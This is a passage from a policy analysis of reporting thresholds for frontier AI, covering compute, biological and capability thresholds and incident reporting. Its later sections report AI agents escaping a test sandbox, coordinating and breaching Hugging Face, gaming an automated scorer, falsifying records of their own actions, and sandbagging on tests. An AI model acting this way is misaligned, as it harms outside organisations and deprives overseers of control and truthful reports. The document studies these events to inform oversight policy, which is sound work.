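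Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of a run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. Its median projection is about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figures are about 10 and 61 if investment levels off, and about 80 and 528 if it booms.

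The close agreement between the two forecasts is weak confirmation because both rely on the same database. The database includes only models that are publicly known and notable, for instance because they are highly cited or widely used. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 operations and considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

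Actual counts are hard to compare with the forecasts. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 ends in mid-2025 and contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch marks as speculative. To reach the median forecasts, the number above 10^25 would have to more than double in about 18 months, and the number above 10^26 would have to grow about twelvefold.

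Some signs suggest that this has not happened. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than Grok 3 had used in early 2025. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached roughly 5 × 10^27 by then. Stanford HAI reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, while Epoch assumed in its median forecast that the number would rise by 18 per cent a year. But companies have become more secretive over the same period, so the largest models may be missing from the public record. This uncertainty is a reason to require developers to report compute to an authority, since even specialists can no longer count the models that existing laws cover.

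The number of models covered can rise without adding many companies. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the models. An incident reporting system would therefore gain few participants as the number of models rose. The workload would grow faster under the EU's arrangement, in which signatories of the Code of Practice send a separate report on each model.

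Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models it covers at the end of 2026, from 24 to 77, according to Kumar and Manning's figures. Many of the added models would be comparable in scale to GPT-4, which researchers now know well. Others would be new, efficient models whose abilities might surprise people, but compute alone is not enough to distinguish them from the older ones.

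The authority could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 2025 and 2028, about 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of that run's compute. A relative threshold keeps the authority's attention on the least familiar models, but it would exclude a copy trained with less compute even sooner than a fixed threshold would.

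### The threshold for biological models

The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The order did not explain the figure, so it is an uncertain precedent for setting lower thresholds where hazards are less well understood. Its drafters may have been responding to poor understanding, but they may also have thought the hazard was more serious, or noticed that biological models are smaller.

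Size explains much of the difference. When Biden signed the order, the largest general model on Epoch's list was GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies only one biological model above 10^23, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 6 × 10^23. GPT-4 had used about 35 times as much compute. If the drafters did not know about the Chinese model, the largest biological model they had in mind was below 10^23, and GPT-4 had used more than 200 times as much compute as that. A general threshold of 10^26 would have left all biological models unreported for years.

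But size does not explain the whole thousandfold difference. The general threshold was almost five times GPT-4's training compute. A biological threshold set at the same multiple of xTrimoPGLM's compute would have been about 3 × 10^24. The drafters instead chose a figure that one model had already exceeded, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. They seem to have wanted earlier warning about biology than about AI in general.

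The severity of the hazard is a plausible reason for that. The order addressed models that make it easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, and a new pathogen could kill many people. But the threshold does not match this hazard closely. It applies equally to models trained on plant enzymes and models trained on viral sequences, and only about 2 per cent of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, a major public database, come from viruses.

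The word "primarily" creates a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that all known protein sequences would come to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 operations might learn from 10 trillion tokens, so its training data could include all of those sequences and still be mostly non-biological. The model would fall under the general threshold and go unreported, although it might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller biological model that its developer had to report. Meta's Galactica-120B, which learned partly from biological databases and used more than 10^23 operations, probably escaped the reporting requirement in this way.

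Poor understanding of the hazard is the reason with the least direct support. In 2023 people could describe how a biological model might contribute to harm, but not how likely that was. In that sense the hazard was poorly understood, but the order set no lower threshold for other hazards with the same problem, such as a model that evades human control. More likely, the drafters picked out biology because the possible harm was grave, and set the number low mainly because the models were small. Someone who wants a lower threshold for every poorly understood hazard would need further evidence to cite the order as a precedent.

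### What the biological threshold caught

When the order took effect, no publicly known American model was above the biological threshold. xTrimoPGLM was above it, but it came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, and the order's reporting duty applied to American companies.

Epoch expected this to change quickly. Its first analysis found that the compute used for biological models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years. Even at the lower rate, the largest run would have reached about 10^26 operations by the end of 2025. But Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which examined more than 360 models, found that the rapid growth lasted from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed. A later survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Among those whose compute Epoch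 could estimate, the totals ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The largest biological models are now well above the old threshold, but they use about a hundred times less compute than the leading general models and are not covered by the American state laws.

The same survey casts doubt on using compute for this purpose at all. Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. It also reports that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold. A compute threshold would therefore tend to catch the language models first, whether or not they were more dangerous.

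About one in five of the models in the survey is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. The most popular base is ESM-2, a family of protein models that other developers used for 58 of the 253 fine-tuned models. No ESM-2 model had crossed 10^23 at the time of Epoch's first analysis. A small team can therefore start from an existing model, add data on a particular task and stay far below the threshold.

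Lowering the threshold further would cover many more of these models, but it would also extend reporting to more universities, which produce the vast majority of the biological models that Epoch counted. A training run of 10^24 operations costs millions of dollars, so one of 10^23 would cost roughly a tenth of that, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. Heim's argument that compute thresholds spare academic researchers is true at 10^26 operations but much less so at 10^23.

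The authority might not learn much from these laboratories either, at least at first. Developers reported testing only 2.3 per cent of the models in the survey, or about 28, for dangerous abilities before release. Frontier language models made up 68 per cent of those, leaving about nine models of other kinds. The executive order asked for the results of safety tests, but most developers of biological models would have had none to send. For reports to be useful, they would have to describe the model's training data and purpose, or the law would have to require some testing.

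A threshold based on training data might track the hazard better than one based on compute. An authority could require developers to report any model trained on sequences from viruses that infect people, however little compute they used. Epoch identified the training data of 1,009 models in its survey, and 38 of them used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. That is few enough for an authority to read a short report on each. The rule would also cover small models that no plausible compute threshold would catch, as well as general models trained on the same sequences.

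Such a rule would still miss some routes to the same ability. Developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data for Evo 2, a genetic model with 40 billion parameters, and for the openly available version of another model, ESM3. Epoch AI warns that when such a model's weights are public, someone else can fine-tune it on the missing data and recover the ability. That person would have to report the new model under a data threshold, but a threshold of 10^23 operations would apply only if it also counted the original training.

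## Setting a threshold from measured capability

A model crosses a capability threshold when it can do something dangerous, however much compute went into training it. Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies mostly use these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but a legislature could use the same method to decide when a developer must report.

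### From a path to harm to a report

To set a capability threshold, somebody has to describe a path to harm, name the ability it requires, choose a test of that ability, set a pass mark, and decide which results must go to the authority. Each step is harder when people understand the hazard poorly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to look for a path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what a model could contribute, or they can start with the model's abilities and ask how people could misuse them. If neither approach produces a believable path, there is nothing to test. The Forum calls the risks of autonomous behaviour "entirely novel" and says they lack established methods of assessment. It also warns developers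 against becoming too speculative.

The next step is to name the ability. For one path to a biological weapon, Meta's framework names "PhD level proficiency in biology". Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. This works if the analysts know the main paths, but if they have missed one, a model that lacks an ability on their list may still do damage by that path. Caputo, Campos and colleagues warn in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that tests can overlook risks from models with "jagged" abilities, meaning models that are much better at some tasks than others.

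A test usually measures a substitute for the dangerous ability, because no responsible developer will ask a model to help make a real weapon. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, suggests benchmarks such as BioLP-Bench, which covers biology laboratory protocols. A poor score is weak evidence of safety, since users may later find better tools or prompts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

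The pass mark is the score at which a model counts as having the ability. On BioLP-Bench, METR's template lists scores of 38.4 per cent for the average human expert, 33 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 20 per cent for its older GPT-4o. Neither model would have reached a pass mark of 38 per cent, but o1 would have passed at 25 per cent. Determining which mark is right requires comparing the scores with what people manage to do in a laboratory with a model's help, which is impossible for a hazard whose path to harm is unknown.

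Developers also have to choose a baseline. Some compare a model with the tools available in a fixed year, while others ask how much the model adds to what people can already do. The Forum warns that the second approach allows "risk creep". Suppose a company must report a model only if it is at least 5 per cent more capable than the best one available. Ten successive models, each 4 per cent more capable than the last, would raise capability by 48 per cent, and the company would not have to report any of them. A fixed baseline avoids this, though it will eventually make every new model reportable.

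Finally, the law must specify which result triggers the report. At OpenAI, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, laboratory studies or outside evaluation. A legal duty to report could begin with the high automated score, the request for a deep dive or the formal finding that the model has crossed the threshold. For a poorly understood hazard, the request for a deep dive is a good trigger because it shows that the company's own specialists could not settle the matter with their usual tests.

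### One model, three measurements

Even a widely used measure of capability can be too unstable to base a legal duty on. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

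The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a law required a report at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would be far below the threshold under one scoring method and above it under the other two. A developer free to choose the method would presumably choose the one that gave 11.3 hours.

The authority could prescribe a method for measuring capability in advance, but it would have to foresee how models might cheat. It could instead require a report if any reasonable method puts the model above the threshold, and ask for all the figures. That rule would have required a report on GPT-5.6 Sol and shown the authority how much the cheating affected the measurement. When a hazard is poorly understood, the difference between the figures may be more useful than any one of them.

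### What a lower pass mark costs

The pass mark determines how many dangerous models a test misses and how many harmless ones it flags. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it does not flag. Lowering the pass mark raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers test 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous, and must report every model the test flags.

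| | Higher pass mark | Lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Dangerous models found | 40 | 47 or 48 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Harmless models flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Total reports | 135 | about 333 |
| Reports per dangerous model found | 3.4 | 7.0 |

The last row understates the extra reporting needed to find more dangerous models by lowering the pass mark. Moving from the higher mark to the lower one adds about 198 reports and finds 7.5 more dangerous models on average, or about 26 extra reports for each additional dangerous model.

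At the $150,000 per report assumed earlier, that comes to nearly $4 million. The expense would be worthwhile if each dangerous model would otherwise cause $100 million in damage and a report averted a tenth of it, but not if the report averted only a hundredth. If developers could instead file a short notice that cost $5,000 to write and read, finding each additional dangerous model would cost about $130,000.

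The calculation also depends on how many models are dangerous, which is exactly what nobody knows about a poorly understood hazard. With the same two pass marks, the results would be:

| Dangerous models among 1,000 | Reports per dangerous model found, higher mark | Reports per dangerous model found, lower mark | Extra reports for each additional dangerous model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 64 | about 266 |
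| 50 | 3.4 | 7.0 | about 26 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.3 | about 6 |

A lower mark adds few reports on harmless models for each extra dangerous model it catches if one model in five is dangerous, but very many if only one in 200 is. Critics of low thresholds can therefore cite the first row and supporters the last, and arithmetic cannot settle which of them is right.

Testers also would not know the test's true sensitivity. To measure it, they need models they already know are dangerous. If they had ten and the test caught eight, the estimate would be 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. Among 50 dangerous models, the test might miss anywhere from one to 28. For a hazard that has never caused harm, testers may have no confirmed dangerous models.

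### How companies treat hazards they cannot yet measure

OpenAI classified its most recent models under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds only for "tracked categories", which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a hazard must have tests that closely track it and an identifiable causal path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

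The first two criteria exclude most poorly understood hazards. OpenAI puts several of these into "research categories" instead. They include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, its ability to undermine safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The company promises to study how these hazards could lead to harm, develop better tests and publish summaries "where feasible", but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

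An earlier version of the framework tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In the second version, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to its research categories, because it considered their threat models too immature. OpenAI therefore made fewer commitments about the hazards it understood less. That makes sense for safeguards, which are hard to design when nobody can describe how the harm would occur, but less sense for reporting, because an authority has the most to learn about these hazards.

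The research categories have some effect on OpenAI's decisions. For example, if the company suspects sandbagging, it may replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, so uncertainty leads to stricter treatment.

Other companies are also more likely to set thresholds for hazards they can describe. METR found that the most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some policies cover self-replication, advanced persuasion or models that hide their aims from their developers.

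The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework includes risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The legal duty seems to have produced tiers for risks that OpenAI's own criteria had left out, although requiring measurable tiers could encourage companies to choose whatever is easiest to measure.

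### Between two thresholds

Anthropic has one threshold for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but it added protections related to both. A rule that required reports only at CB-2 would not have required one for this model, even though the company was worried enough to add those protections.

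A company needs more evidence to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2 than to conclude that it has not. The first conclusion requires evidence covering nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which the company cannot ethically test from end to end, while the second requires only one part of the process where the model's help is missing or uncertain.

A developer could truthfully say that its model does not help with an essential step in creating a biological threat, even if the model greatly raises the chance of completing the whole process. OpenAI divides that process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each stage alone, and that success at one stage does not affect the next. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If a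 model raises the chance to 90 per cent at four stages and does nothing for the fifth, the overall chance rises to about 33 per cent, more than ten times as high.

One commentator on the Mythos 5 decision proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds. Each level would address a particular bottleneck and be triggered by something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would commit to these triggers before seeing the results. In the example above, the company would pass four warning levels while remaining below the final threshold.

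The proposal resembles Pistillo and Stix's scheme for reporting precursory capabilities, but its triggers depend on how much easier a stage has become, so a company would not have to report every model with a basic skill. Warning levels could therefore serve as lower reporting thresholds for hazards whose path is known but whose likelihood is uncertain. Like Pistillo and Stix's scheme, they would not help when the path is unknown. They would also need careful weighting, since removing the hardest bottleneck may matter more than removing three easy ones.

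Caputo and colleagues prefer instead to base intermediate tiers on estimates of probability and damage. They consider cybersecurity a promising candidate because companies already record many attacks. Where such estimates are impossible, they would write representative scenarios of harm. The full scenario would define the top tier, and parts of it would define lower ones. They would use tiers based on capability alone, the companies' usual method, only if scenarios failed too.

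### Cheap tests before the hazard appears

METR's template, meant for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, starts with tests that cost little to run. The developer sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below human experts' scores on public benchmarks in biology, cyber offence and AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must begin more thorough testing and tell its chief executive and an outside auditor, though the model is not presumed dangerous.

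This works like a low reporting threshold, except that the reports go to the auditor instead of a government. Every three to six months, the auditor also receives the latest scores and forecasts of when models will reach the thresholds. Many of the reports would concern harmless models, but they would be short and would arrive before the company had made any alarming discovery.

The template also sets general capability thresholds on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A model that reaches any of them gets the fuller evaluation, even if it scores low on the hazard tests. This is the most useful part of the template for a hazard with no known path to harm, because it works even if no one has identified the hazard.

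METR left the pass marks blank for each company to fill in and based its examples on the leading models of 2024. Pass marks set at that level would now catch so many models that they would be little help in deciding which ones deserved attention. The general threshold can alert the authority to an unfamiliar model, but the authority would still need another way to work out what to look for.

### "Cannot rule out"

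On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this assessment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High, one level below Critical.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI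 had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company still tightened security, monitored Astra's use of tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI reached a firm conclusion on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the evidence had changed. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

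Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the built-in isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. A reporting duty triggered by the firm finding would have begun only two days before release, so with a seven-day deadline the report could have arrived after the release. A duty triggered by "cannot rule out" would have begun 27 days before release. OpenAI chose to announce its doubt publicly, but another company might not.

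Like the EU's presumption about large models, a "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Poor tests then bring the report forward instead of delaying it, which gives the developer a reason to improve them. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, which gives the company some reason to put off a formal finding. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, putting off the finding would not delay the report.

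Taken literally, however, the standard has no lower limit. Nobody can completely rule out an unfamiliar ability in a capable model, and a company that feared a fine could report everything. The same problem leads banks to file reports on innocent customers.

Under METR's template, a developer rules out a dangerous ability by identifying a simpler task that any model with that ability could almost certainly do. It then shows that its own model cannot do the task, even after a serious effort to make it succeed. A legislature could adopt this definition of ruling out an ability and require a report only when the developer cannot find such a task or its model completes it. The method works for cyberattacks, where experts can name many simpler tasks, but it is weak for hazards whose component skills are unknown.

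### A definition that experts keep current

Legislators could define a dangerous capability in words and let an expert body choose the tests and pass marks. The main argument for this is that tests go out of date. A model cannot score above 100 per cent, so ExploitBench can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. A statute that named the test would need amending after a single release.

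Levels can go out of date too. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so a duty to report each new level would not distinguish this model from Astra. An expert body could add another level.

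The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold, and expects the boundary to move as models, tools and permissions change. This definition suits a research report, but a company could not tell from it whether it had to file. Developers need a published list of tests and threshold scores, and enough notice to run the tests, before anyone can fairly punish them for not reporting.

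An expert body would also depend on the companies it oversees. OpenAI had the unreleased model, the specialists and the computing power to create a replacement test within weeks, and few public bodies could match that. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government institutes supply information about attackers and the wider environment while companies evaluate their models. They also note that companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable, which they regard as a political question. An expert body could set the pass marks even if companies still wrote many of the tests.

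The body could respond quickly to poorly understood hazards, adding a capability to the list after a few reports of strange behaviour without waiting for new legislation. But someone would still have to send those first reports, so even an up-to-date list cannot replace a duty to report unexpected behaviour.

### Compute first, then a test

Heim recommends using compute as the first filter. Developers would then test only the models above the compute threshold, and the results would determine each model's reporting tier.

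Companies already use similar sequences. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) starts with monitoring for leading indicators, followed by a deeper assessment. METR's template repeats its full evaluation whenever a model uses four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) as the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month rule covers abilities that people add to a model after training.

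The sequence can reduce the number of harmless models that a low pass mark flags. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 models in the earlier example exceed the compute threshold, including 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. Developers test only those 300, using the lower pass mark. They find about 43 dangerous models and flag about 77 harmless ones, for a total of roughly 120 reports, or 2.8 for each dangerous model found. Applying the higher pass mark to all 1,000 models found only 40 dangerous ones and produced 135 reports.

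This result depends on compute being a reasonable guide to danger. In the example, a model above the compute threshold is about 21 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it. If only 15 of the 300 models were dangerous, the same share as in the whole group, the two-stage system would miss about 36 of the 50 dangerous models.

Even in the favourable case, nobody tests the five dangerous models below the compute threshold. A second trigger for testing, besides compute, could catch some of them. METR's template applies the fuller evaluation to any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, and OpenAI's framework covers distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability. A legislature could adopt both conditions.

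A large model is harder to place in a tier when no adequate test exists for a hazard. If the tier depended on a positive result, the model would fall into the lowest tier because nobody could measure the hazard. The law could instead place it in a middle tier, where the developer sends a short notice describing what it tried to test, what it could not determine and any unexpected behaviour. A model would move down when the developer showed that the model lacked a skill the hazard requires, and up when deeper testing still could not rule out a named danger. Only models above the compute threshold would start in the middle tier, which would keep the number of notices manageable.

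## Near misses and the agent incidents of 2026

Compute and capability thresholds apply before anything has gone wrong. For incident reports, legislators have to decide how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. California requires a report only when there is death, injury or catastrophic harm, or when a model deceives its developer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered California's law.

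### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the life of an incident into stages. It begins with a hazard, which is a condition within the system. When somebody exposes the system to an outside environment, the hazard becomes a "situation", in which an incident is possible. The incident is either a near miss or a harm event.

Suppose an agent tends to break security rules when it cannot finish a task any other way. That tendency is the hazard, and connecting the agent to a network creates the exposure. If the agent then gets into another company's server and changes nothing, that company has had a near miss. If it deletes customer records, the company has suffered harm.

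Most incidents do not cause serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused no harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events.

With ratios like these, an authority that receives only reports of harm will get few reports about new failures. Suppose a new fault has produced 100 events, and there are 300 near misses for every harm event. The chance that at least one of the 100 caused harm is about 28 per cent, so the authority would probably have received no reports. If developers also had to report near misses, it could have learned of the fault from the first event.

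AI incidents may not have the same ratio of near misses to serious harm as hospital incidents. Copies of a model share its faults, and a developer can run thousands of them at once, so serious harm could follow the first near miss within hours. A near miss also reveals little about a disaster that would begin differently.

California's choice is not unusual. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting in safety-critical industries generally covers severe harm, and that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. But many of those industries have a system for near misses, while the Cal OES portal has no separate category for them.

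Whether an event is a near miss also depends on how the law defines harm. A break-in at a company's servers harms the company, but it is a near miss under a law that counts only deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses as harm.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data.

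Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company had not intended to release.

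Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It was also first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. At that point it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and disclosed the link on 21 July.

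In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an authority could have learned of the May discovery about six weeks before the breach.

It is harder to say what the authority would have done with the information. OpenAI's own staff had it and the expertise to interpret it, and the company continued anyway. A state office with fewer specialists might not have judged the danger any better. But a legal duty to report might have made somebody senior at OpenAI look at the evidence in May.

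Other developers seem to have benefited from the disclosure. Within days Anthropic said that its models had got into three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed similar events. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly identified incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If news of one failure leads other companies to search their own records and find more, a report can be valuable even when the authority that receives it only passes on the warning.

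These disclosures still don't show how common such events are. When KQED reported on the breach in July, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, though similar incidents could have occurred without being disclosed. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, but the incident became public only in September, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

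### What the outside reviewers could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, where the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done.

Their review covered 26 June to 13 July but focused on the last week. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation, or its plans to prevent another breach. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

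The period under review began about a month after the first warning signs. Mission Local also reports that the reviewers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI's own report, which the reviewers did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

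Even this narrow review changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer could secure every answer key and still leave agents with a reason to attack the scorer.

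A 15-day reporting deadline, counted from OpenAI's announcement, would have fallen on 5 August, three weeks before the reviewers published. An incident report filed by then might well have contained the earlier explanation. A short first report can alert an authority to a new kind of failure, but the authority also needs a later report if it wants to know why the failure happened.

METR has proposed much fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, these would establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. OpenAI's report already contains one such finding, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

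### Applying California's definition

The Hugging Face breach clearly falls outside two of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. The first, on model weights, and the third, on loss of control, require death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the attack injured nobody.

The second category is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The breach involved two of the statute's listed routes to catastrophe, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but the published accounts describe nothing close to the casualties or property damage that the statute requires. "Materialization" more naturally means that the catastrophe has happened, although someone could argue that any harm counts once events have started down a listed route.

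The fourth category, deception of the developer, requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Journalists have described that exclusion too broadly. KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local says that the reporting requirements cover incidents outside an evaluation. The definition that the California State Assembly analysed includes the exclusion only in its fourth category, and only for tests designed to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion arguably does not apply if the agents deceived OpenAI along the way.

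The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because a company that had to report every time a model did what a test was designed to elicit would have a reason to run fewer tests. But a test can also produce behaviour that nobody requested. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. KQED reported that the model also went further than the researcher had asked and found a way to the wider internet. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could treat all of this behaviour as part of the test.

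Something similar happened with data breaches. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

There is some evidence of deception in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that in roughly 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test rather than deception "against the frontier developer". The state could answer that the scorer was part of OpenAI's evaluation, and that false records would mislead anyone who relied on them to monitor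 the agents.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for several days without human direction, which suggests a higher risk of catastrophe, but they were trying to pass a test and did limited damage. The breach might therefore have been reportable, but only under the fourth category.

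### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow is deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. He spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records, the evidence most relevant to the fourth category.

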